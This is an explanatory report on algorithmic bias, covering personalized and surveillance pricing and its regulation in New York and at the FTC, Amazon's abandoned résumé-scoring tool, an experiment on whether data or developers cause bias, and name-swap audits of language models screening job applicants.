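| Younger residents | 0.69 | 69% |
| More educated residents | 0.24 | 57% |

The last column converts d into the chance that a random fare from one side is higher than a random fare from the other, assuming fares follow a bell curve. With no gap, the chance would be 50%. The gap for race is real but modest, and the gap for age is about twice as large.

Because the records contain no information about individual riders, they can't show that a Black rider paid more than a white rider for the same trip. Fares per mile can also differ when the same pricing formula applies everywhere. If every ride costs $3 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile and a ten-mile trip $1.30. A neighborhood where people take short trips will therefore look expensive. Chicago also rounds fares to the nearest $2.50, which adds a lot of noise on a $5 ride.

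Pandey and Caliskan attribute the gaps to pricing algorithms that learned from patterns of demand. They may be right, but the records do not include the algorithms, and traffic or a shortage of nearby drivers could produce some of the same gaps. Fares were higher in poorer neighborhoods but also in better-educated ones, so the results do not consistently favor socially advantaged areas.

### What pricing firms can do with personal data

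In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to explain how they help sellers set prices. Star Tribune's *FTC orders 8 companies to provide information on 'surveillance pricing' practices* lists Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase among them, along with specialist firms such as Revionics and Bloomreach. After studying documents from six of the companies, the agency's staff published their first findings in January 2025 in *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries*.

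The staff found that the companies' tools could use a person's precise location, browsing history, mouse movements on a page and products left in an online cart. Together, the companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. To protect confidential information, the staff used invented examples. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The findings show what these tools could do, but not how many sellers used them to set individual prices or which customers paid more.

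Andrew Ferguson, then one of the agency's commissioners, voted against publishing the report because he considered it premature. He became chairman days later and closed the public comment period more than two months early, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC releases initial findings on surveillance pricing study*.

Nobody has since produced a good public estimate of how common the practice is. In August 2026 the FTC still described its extent as "not well understood". Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks the practice is not widespread among mainstream retailers but is "cropping up more and more". He distinguishes it from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any moment.

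The individual tests that people cite are small, and some show the opposite pattern from Staples. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a 2025 test in which a reporter changed a browser's location and saw higher prices for the same New York hotel rooms when the browser appeared to be in San Francisco than in Phoenix or the Midwest. Smalley also reports that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over an app that showed lower prices in the parking lot than inside the store. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports the reverse, with a television costing $499 inside and $599 outside. In both accounts, the price depended on whether the shopper was inside the store, which has no obvious link to race or income.

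### Instacart's price tests

The best recent measurement was of prices on Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. In September 2025, 437 volunteers checked the prices of the same products at the same stores at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union ran the project and published the results in *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). Almost three quarters of the products had more than one price, and some had five. At one Washington supermarket, the price of the same dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

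This design removes the usual objection that a price changed between two visits. But, as with Amazon's DVD prices in 2000, price differences between shoppers don't show whether the company assigned prices at random or based them on what it knew about each customer. A company can assign prices at random to find the best single price for everybody.

Instacart said its tests were random and used no personal or demographic data. The volunteers' results are consistent with this. To detect personalization, researchers would have to record people's characteristics and check whether the same types of people consistently got higher prices across many products. If the assignment was random, income and race would not affect prices on average, and the tests would not be biased in the sense used here.

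The NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* reports price gaps of up to 23% on a single product. It also gives the most quoted figure, a possible cost of about $1,200 a year to a family of four. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices. If Instacart randomly assigned shoppers to new groups for each test, most families would sometimes pay more and sometimes less.

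On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced that retailers could no longer run such price tests on its platform. Retailers could still charge different prices at different branches, so the change did not address price gaps between neighborhoods.

Random price tests can also be the first step toward personalized prices, because they show a company which customers keep buying when the price goes up. The main experiment that economists cite in defense of personalized pricing began this way.

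### The case for personalized prices

In 2015, Dubé and Misra ran two pricing experiments with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs, and published the results in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). ZipRecruiter was charging $99 a month. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned each of nearly 8,000 new customers one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399, and recorded who subscribed. They then trained a model to estimate how employers' response to price varied with the details they gave at registration, such as location and type of job. In the second experiment, they tested the model's prices on other new customers.

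ZipRecruiter had been charging much less than the most profitable single price. Dubé and Misra estimated that switching to that price would raise its profit by 55%, and that personalized prices would add another 19%. More than 60% of customers would be better off with personalized prices than with the most profitable single price. The rest would pay more, and their losses would exceed the others' gains.

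A simple example shows how most buyers can gain while buyers as a whole lose. Suppose a seller with no costs has 60 small firms and 40 large firms as potential customers. The small firms value its service at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $200 a month, and the large firms at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $300. The seller can either charge one price or set a separate price for each size of firm:

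| | One price for all | Price by size of firm |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | $115 | $100 |
| Large firms | $115 | $150 |
| Seller's revenue | $5,769 | $6,000 |
| Buyers' total gain | $3,346 | $3,000 |

Sixty of the 100 firms are now offered a lower price, and a few more small firms can afford the service. If the customers who value a product least are also the poorest, prices like these help them at the expense of richer customers. Dubé and Misra find that personalized pricing can increase total consumer welfare if society gives extra weight to gains by those who would otherwise benefit least.

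Competition may also protect buyers. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) gives the example of a milk buyer who sees the price before paying and may know several nearby stores that sell the same milk. A store that overestimates what that buyer will pay loses the sale.

### The critics' reply

Most ZipRecruiter customers do better under personalized prices than they would under the most profitable single price, but that single price is far above the $99 they were actually paying. A company that starts personalizing prices may be replacing a low price that it had never tried to optimize. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about poor households.

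Critics also doubt that people with little money will get the lowest prices. People may be willing to pay a high price because they are rich or because they have no alternative. Most of the examples in the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) concern the second situation. They include a food delivery company that charges more to people who seem unable to leave home, and a ride-hailing company that charges more to users without a rival's app on their phones. Staples customers who lived far from a rival store were in a similar position, and their areas had lower incomes on average. The argument about milk works for people with several shops nearby, which these customers lacked.

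The research doesn't establish a general rule that supports either side. The FTC concludes from a small number of studies that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. One of those it cites, Rhodes and Zhou (2024), found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can. Dubé and Misra's simulations suggest that more detailed data can raise or lower buyers' total gain. Whether poorer people pay less therefore seems to depend on the product, the data and how many competing sellers they can reach.

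Some critics would object even if most buyers paid less, because they consider it unfair for a company to study individuals to find out the most each will pay. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers used to have the advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set".

### New York's disclosure law

New York State passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in May 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000.

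The National Retail Federation sued to block the law, arguing that the required sentence was misleading and violated the constitutional right to free speech. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed the case in October 2025 because he considered the sentence factual and uncontroversial. The law took effect on 10 November 2025.

Washington Post subscribers learned from a notice that the newspaper used an algorithm to set their prices, and a lawsuit filed in June 2026 alleges that this was unfair and deceptive, Novak (2026) reports in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*.

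The law has no general exemption for loyalty discounts, so a shop that uses purchase history to set a lower price must show the same notice as one that uses it to set a higher price. The wording is also the same when the price is based on a protected characteristic. A customer who sees the notice can't tell whether the company used their race, postcode or last ten orders, or whether they are paying more than anyone else.

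### State and city bans

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and voted to ban surveillance pricing, which the bill defines as letting an algorithm use personal data, wholly or partly, to charge customers different amounts for the same product. The bill exempts "bona fide custom discounts". According to Campbell (2026), *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*, it protects loyalty programs that customers choose to join.

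Opponents consider the exemption too narrow. A leaflet by the Business Council of New York State (2026) quotes a clause that excludes discounts based on any personal data outside a specified list. The council argues that a business could break the law by using an algorithm to offer someone a lower price. According to Smalley, Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by mid-November, and supporters worried she might weaken it first.

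New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have similar bans, Smalley reports, and Seattle became the first city with one in October 2026. The New York City Council passed its bill on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) gives almost the same definition as the state bill and a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the result but had not signed the bill as of 4 December. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

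The city's bill permits "bona fide discounts", which the council describes as "legitimate and transparent" discounts and rewards, such as loyalty programs and reductions for students and veterans. The scope of this exception is open to dispute. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, told the council that a restaurant would break the law by sending a "we miss you" offer to people who had stopped coming. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which would enforce the ban, wanted to let consumers sue and to stop companies from using data collected for a discount program for any harmful purpose.

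The definitions in both New York bills cover personal data in general and do not single out protected characteristics. They would apply to a company that used either race or browsing history to set individual prices. They would not apply to a supermarket chain that charged everybody more at one branch without using any personal data, even if most people nearby were poor or belonged to one racial group.

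It is less clear how the city's ban would apply to prices like those of Staples and the Princeton Review. According to the NYC Food Policy Center, the bill as introduced in May covered data on a shopper's location, which suggests that it could have prohibited both companies' prices. But that version also allowed price differences that reflected the actual cost of providing a product, and both companies had cited their costs to explain their prices.

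### The Federal Trade Commission in 2026

The FTC proposed its own approach on 19 August 2026 in a draft policy statement, which it approved by two votes to none. The statement would not ban personalized pricing, because the agency believes Congress has not given it the power to do so in all circumstances. Under the draft, where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a company should disclose that a price is personalized, on what basis, and which types of data it used. A company that failed to do so would probably be breaking the federal law against unfair or deceptive practices.

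This standard is more demanding than New York's one-sentence notice. The FTC writes that telling customers only that a price was "specially selected" for them would probably be misleading. An adequate notice could explain that the company used earlier purchases on the same account to estimate how much the customer was willing to pay. The customer could then at least correct an error or shop elsewhere.

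The draft contains no exemption for loyalty discounts. It warns only that a company may deceive customers who believe they are getting a discount for past purchases when their price is higher because of their income or their shopping elsewhere. Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) observes that the agency has not explained how to distinguish legitimate loyalty discounts from exploitative personalization. The draft also has no provision on protected characteristics. Its examples include a medical emergency and a household with several children, but none involves race or sex.

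The privacy group EPIC and four other organizations want the FTC to consider a ban. In a comment filed on 25 September, the last day for comments, they argued that disclosure "does not lower the price charged" and gives people no realistic way to act on what they learn. They also dispute the agency's view of its own powers. The FTC's statement is still a proposal, and even a final version would not bind companies. The agency would have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law.

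On 28 October the FTC began collecting the evidence it lacks by ordering Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to describe the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices and, where relevant, drivers' and couriers' pay. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The agency wants to know whether prices vary with factors such as "participation in loyalty programs" (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

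Each company must reply within 45 days of receiving its order, so the first answers are due around mid-December. They should show which data the companies use. To learn whether poorer customers or particular racial groups pay more, the FTC would also have to match actual prices to information about the people who paid them.

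## Amazon's résumé-scoring tool, and whether data or developers cause the bias

Amazon's résumé-scoring tool may have learned from prejudiced decisions, which none of the programs in the pricing cases clearly did. Almost everything the public knows about the tool comes from one Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project.

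### What Amazon built

Amazon began the project in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting and rate candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One source said managers hoped to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

The team created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models looked for patterns in ten years of applications to Amazon, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the tool did not treat men and women equally for software developer jobs and other technical posts. It gave lower scores to résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges, which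 the sources did not name. It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral toward the terms it had found. The sources told Dastin that the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

### How word counts turn into a penalty

Amazon has never published its method, but a much simpler program can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 applicants. It hired 180 men and 20 women and rejected 600 men and 200 women, so it hired 23% of the men but only 9% of the women. The program has no data on anyone's sex. For each word in the résumés, it calculates the share of hired applicants who used it and divides that by the share of rejected applicants who used it.

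| Word | Hired applicants who used it (of 200) | Rejected applicants who used it (of 800) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | 4 (2%) | 40 (5%) | 0.40 |
| Name of a women's college | 2 (1%) | 20 (2.5%) | 0.40 |
| "volunteered" | 26 (13%) | 140 (17.5%) | 0.74 |
| "executed" | 74 (37%) | 260 (32.5%) | 1.14 |
| "Java" | 120 (60%) | 480 (60%) | 1.00 |

In this example, none of the words is related to ability. Women used "volunteered" four times as often as men, and men used "executed" four times as often as women. Both sexes were equally likely to mention Java, a programming language, so that word has no effect. Amazon's models also learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared.

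To score a new applicant, the program starts with the overall odds of being hired, which are 200 to 800, or 0.25. It then multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the résumé. (Adding the logarithms of the ratios gives the same result, so those logarithms work like the weights in an ordinary scoring formula.)

- A woman who writes "Java", "volunteered" and "women's": 0.25 × 1.00 × 0.74 × 0.40 = 0.074, a 7% chance
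- A man who writes "Java" and "executed": 0.25 × 1.00 × 1.14 = 0.285, a 22% chance

The penalty comes from the difference in hiring rates. If the company had hired the same share of women as of men, every ratio in the table would be 1, even if nine-tenths of the applicants were men. So a mostly male pile of résumés, the cause Dastin gives, would not by itself produce a penalty in a program that compares hired applicants with rejected ones.

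A shortage of women among past applicants could be enough to bias a program that looks for people who resemble those applicants. Suppose "women's" appeared on 2% of the résumés Amazon had received and on 5% of the profiles its software found on the web. A program that compared the two collections would also calculate a ratio of 0.40, even if Amazon's recruiters had treated every woman fairly.

It is unclear which type Amazon built. Dastin doesn't say what outcome, if any, the models were meant to predict. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman (2018) writes that Amazon used the résumés of its existing engineers. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) write that the model learned from historical hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Only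 Parasurama and Sedoc's account requires that Amazon hired women at a lower rate than men.

### Why editing the words was not enough

If the developers in the example set the ratio for "women's" to 1, the woman's chance rises from 7% to 16%. That is still below the man's 22%, because "volunteered" still lowers her chance and "executed" still raises his. Three words like "volunteered" would together lower her odds about as much as "women's" did.

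Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much information about sex remains in a résumé after this kind of editing. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched each man with a woman who had similar skills and experience and the same degree level and field of study, then trained programs to guess each applicant's sex. The matching was meant to keep the programs from relying on differences between occupations.

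Their measure is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. They tested both a simple model based on word counts and BigBird, a neural network that can also use context and writing style.

| Removed from the résumés | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
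| Also words such as "waitress" and "salesman" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same items | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling terms | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

The terms that pointed most strongly to women included "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college. "Grace" and "Hopper" also ranked near the top, presumably because of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. "Eagle" and "scout" pointed to men. The verbs "volunteered" and "organized" pointed to women, and "founded" and "competed" to men. "Executed" and "captured", which Amazon's tool reportedly favored, are not among the 20 verbs that pointed most strongly to men, so someone checking a list of suspicious words by hand could easily miss the ones that matter.

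Removing words helps up to a point. Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a program to predict which applicants would get a callback from an employer. They could lower the score for guessing sex to about 0.7 before the callback program performed worse. A general-purpose method for removing gender associations from a language model lowered the score of a third program only from 0.68 to 0.67.

The results for BigBird may make word removal look more effective than it is. Parasurama and Sedoc removed the words from the test résumés without retraining BigBird on the edited text, and a retrained model might have found new clues. On the other hand, a program that can infer an applicant's sex will not necessarily use it in scoring. Its training data must also link sex to the outcome it predicts, as the records of a recruiter who favored men would.

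### The limits of the Amazon evidence

Dastin's sources were anonymous, and the claim about verbs comes from one person. Neither the sources nor Amazon published any scores, so we cannot calculate how many women the tool marked down, by how much, or its impact ratio.

Later accounts often give a more definite reason for the project's end than the original report did. Goodman writes that Amazon canceled it after a year, when the discrimination became clear. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says the company gave up because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination. But Dastin's sources also said the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down with the technology "returning results almost at random". Amazon might well have abandoned a tool that bad even if it had treated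 men and women equally.

The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon declined to comment in an earlier version of the article, which Arab News (2018) carried under the same headline. In the updated version, the company says the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but does not dispute that recruiters saw its recommendations. Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the recommendations to find people to contact and then assessed them in the usual way. There is no evidence that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

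Amazon kept working on automated screening. One of Dastin's sources said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022) describes a leaked memo about a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. Amazon now says on its website that for some types of job, machine learning moves applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. It says it checks results by sex and race and that successful candidates "tend to be more diverse" when it uses this tool, but it gives no figures.

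The case broadly fits the claim that bias reflects society, since men already dominated technical jobs and the models learned from their résumés. But it cannot show whether the data or the developers were more to blame, because the same team chose the data and wrote the software, and nobody tested the effect of changing only the résumés or only the team.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 machine learning engineers to compare data and developers as sources of bias. About 80% were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

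Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's math scores from biographical details like those on a job application. The data came from an international test of adult skills run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The engineers trained their programs on one set of people, then each predicted the scores of 20,000 others, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers had everyone's real scores, so they could measure errors without relying on a manager's opinion of who was good.

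They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative data, and the other three received data with what Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call "realistic sample-selection bias against women" in their advance registration of the experiment. A sample can be biased in this way even if every score in it is correct. Suppose women's and men's real scores are both spread evenly between 200 and 300, with an average of 250. If the sample leaves out all women who scored above 270, the average for the remaining women is 235. A program trained on it will learn to take 15 points off for being a woman.

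| Training data | Other help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less bias than with skewed data |
| Skewed | None | Control group |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly because predictions were less erratic, with little of the gain from lower bias |
| Skewed | The same reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it |

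The researchers also tested the programs on pairs of people who were identical except for their sex, much as Collier had seen an administrator do at St George's. Any difference between the two predictions had to come from the program's use of sex.

Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased predictions were "mostly caused by biased training data". The engineers were randomly assigned their data, so this is much stronger evidence than the Amazon story. Changing the data also reduced the disparity, which meets the hardest part of the test for the claim that bias reflects society.

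Their four-page summary gives a number for only one effect. One-third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers' behavior, because those with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. To vary the incentives, the researchers randomly changed the accuracy that students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn. They suggest that better data gives engineers a reason to work longer because each hour improves the program more.

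The results for the technical advice are less clear. Most engineers who received it didn't follow it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but they may have been better programmers to begin with, since the experiment couldn't randomly assign who understood it.

### The engineers' own backgrounds

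Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women and members of minorities wrote fairer programs. Engineers who showed less bias in a psychological test about gender and careers did not write fairer programs either. One might expect both differences if prejudiced or unrepresentative programmers were an important cause of bias.

This finding is weaker for Black and Latino engineers than for women. Women made up 29% of the engineers, but only about 5% were Black or Latino. That is around 20 people, or about five in each of the four experimental groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

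Background did affect which mistakes the engineers made. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to match than those of a man and a woman, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. Suppose each engineer's predictions are typically off by 10 points in either direction. If two engineers' errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 7 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is off by almost 9.

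But averaging cannot remove a bias that both engineers share. If both programs underrate women by 5 points, so will their average. The experiment therefore supports using mixed teams to make predictions more accurate, but gives less reason to expect those predictions to be fairer to women.

VentureBeat misinterpreted the finding and had to correct its headline and article. The page's address still describes white men as the worst at reducing AI bias, but the corrected article says that, individually, everyone was "more or less equally biased".

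### Developers choose the data too

In the experiment, the researchers chose the data and told the engineers what to predict. At a company, developers or their managers make both decisions. Amazon's own team trained its models on ten years of mostly male résumés. Cowgill and colleagues measured what programmers add to bias after someone else has made those choices, so their result doesn't show that developers matter little overall.

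*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) discusses the experiment alongside the argument that a more diverse workforce would build fairer software. It suggests that people from marginalized groups may be better at noticing the harm that a choice of training data or performance measure would cause. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because the engineers did not choose the training data or the performance measure.

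The choice of what to predict can reverse a bias. Suppose prejudiced recruiters interviewed 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, and 90 of the men (30%) and 50 of the women (50%) passed. A program trained on these records to predict who gets an interview will favor men by three to one, but one trained on the same records to predict who passes the interview will favor women.

The second program could overrate women in general if the recruiters had interviewed only exceptional ones. It will learn more if the recruiters were inconsistent and sometimes interviewed women they would normally have turned away, because the results then show how those women perform. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* develops this idea in a mathematical model, where the amount of bias an algorithm picks up depends on how inconsistent the human decisions were. It also notes that algorithms often seem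 less biased than people, even when they have learned from historical data.

The experiment also covered only one type of bad data, a training sample with the wrong mix of people but accurate test scores. If Amazon's recruiters had rejected good women, the recorded outcomes would have been wrong, and adding more women's résumés with the same unfair outcomes would not have corrected them. An engineer can correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of, but nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

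There has been little direct follow-up to Cowgill and colleagues' experiment. Cowgill's May 2026 CV lists it only as a 2020 conference paper. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) studied how programmers' attitudes to social responsibility and social dominance affect their intention to correct bias. Intentions are weaker evidence than finished programs, especially since most of the engineers who received Cowgill and colleagues' advice on correcting bias didn't follow it.

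## Language models that rank job applicants

Amazon trained its résumé tool on applications the company had received. An employer can now use a large language model instead of training its own tool. These models are trained on vast amounts of general text, then trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Such a model usually hasn't been trained on the employer's past hiring decisions, so it can't copy them. It may still treat applicants differently because of associations with names, colleges or jobs that it learned from other data.

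Researchers disagree about which applicants language models favor. An influential 2024 study found that the models favored White and male names. Most later studies of whether a model would advance a candidate have found that models favor women, and several have found that they favor Black applicants.

### How a language model screens résumés

One method is to measure how closely a résumé's text resembles the job description. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software scales each list to a standard length, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The total is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. With lists of only two numbers, a job description might be (0.6, 0.8) and two résumés (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0):

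- First résumé: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Second résumé: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The employer then reads the résumés with the highest similarity. An applicant's name is part of the text, so a different name changes the numbers slightly.

An employer can ask a model that writes answers, such as ChatGPT, to score each résumé out of 100 or give it a yes or no. The employer can also put several résumés into one request and ask the model to choose between them.

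### How a name-swap audit works

Economists developed the name-swap audit to test human employers. They send applications that are equivalent except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and count the replies. In the largest American experiment of this kind, with about 83,000 applications, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often.

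In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that experiment with language models in place of employers. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to phone each candidate. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name.

The gap comes only from pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. Of the 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes to only the White candidate in 953 and to only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the names made no difference, about 698 of those 1,396 pairs would favor each group, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 40.

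The design isolates the effect of a name well, but a name can also suggest a person's age, class or education. Because the profiles are otherwise identical, the audit doesn't show who would pass the screening in a real pool of applicants, whose qualifications differ.

### The finding that models prefer White men

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, all descended from the same open model, Mistral-7B. They added 120 different first names to 554 résumés and compared the results with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they took the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description and checked whether every group had its proportional share. This gave 27 tests for each comparison:

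| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% of tests |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |

The difference was not statistically significant in the remaining tests. The 85% figure is the share of tests in which White names had an advantage, however small or large.

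The result for race also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, roughly the ratio of the two groups in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common White and Black names, the pattern reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

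So the models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. This would still disadvantage Black applicants, because distinctively Black names are rarer, but it is a different cause from a stereotype about Black workers. Even a small effect can matter, because résumés from the right occupation scored on average only 0.04 higher in similarity than résumés from the wrong one.

Models that generate text showed a similar preference in some early tests. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, preferred candidates with White-associated names in 50% to 95% of 40 occupations, depending on the model and the setting.

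### Studies that found the opposite

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported bias against men in résumé scoring, which they called "overdebiasing". In a much larger study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned names, experience, education and skills at random, which in such a large sample made each group equally qualified.

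| Group | Average score compared with White men | Chance of scoring 80 or more, compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 |

About 35% of all the résumés scored 80 or more. If the four groups were equal in size, roughly 36.3% of Black women and 33.2% of Black men would have reached that score, an impact ratio of 0.91. An employer using this cutoff would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. The gap could still affect many people if thousands of employers used the same model.

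An and colleagues later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favored women and most gave Black men lower scores.

In other tests, Black men benefited too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. When the prompt was short and generic and warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. When Karvonen and Marks added the name, location and workplace culture of a real company, such as Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to interview Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small,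 an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

When the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the gap in the three commercial models disappeared. It came back when the request also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a clear bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 points. The requests hardly described the job, which is a weakness because real screening depends heavily on the job's requirements.

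### The 2026 audits

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers, the newest released in April 2026. GPT-3.5 was the only one that clearly favored White or male names. Some of the others:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for White names | 1.92 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 points for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points for Black names | 2.12 points for women |
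| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points for Black names | 0.18 points for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 points for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The largest gap by race, 3.01 points in favor of Black names, was in a small version of Llama 3.1. A larger Llama model released four months later had no clear gap by race. These gaps are mostly smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps because the requests contained only the company's name and the job's title, location and date.

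Women do worse when models estimate salaries. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

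The male and female versions differed in their descriptions of the applicant as well as in the name. A man might be called "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately. The masculine wording raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Much of the pay gap therefore came from adjectives that the researchers had added, though real résumés and references often contain similar language.

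### What could explain the reversal

The task makes a large difference to the results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' study, but it advanced men more often in Gao and colleagues' and estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues'. The teams may have used different versions of the model, and their résumés differed, but it is hard to describe GPT-3.5 as simply biased for or against women. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models had a different task, which was to measure similarity rather than answer questions about candidates.

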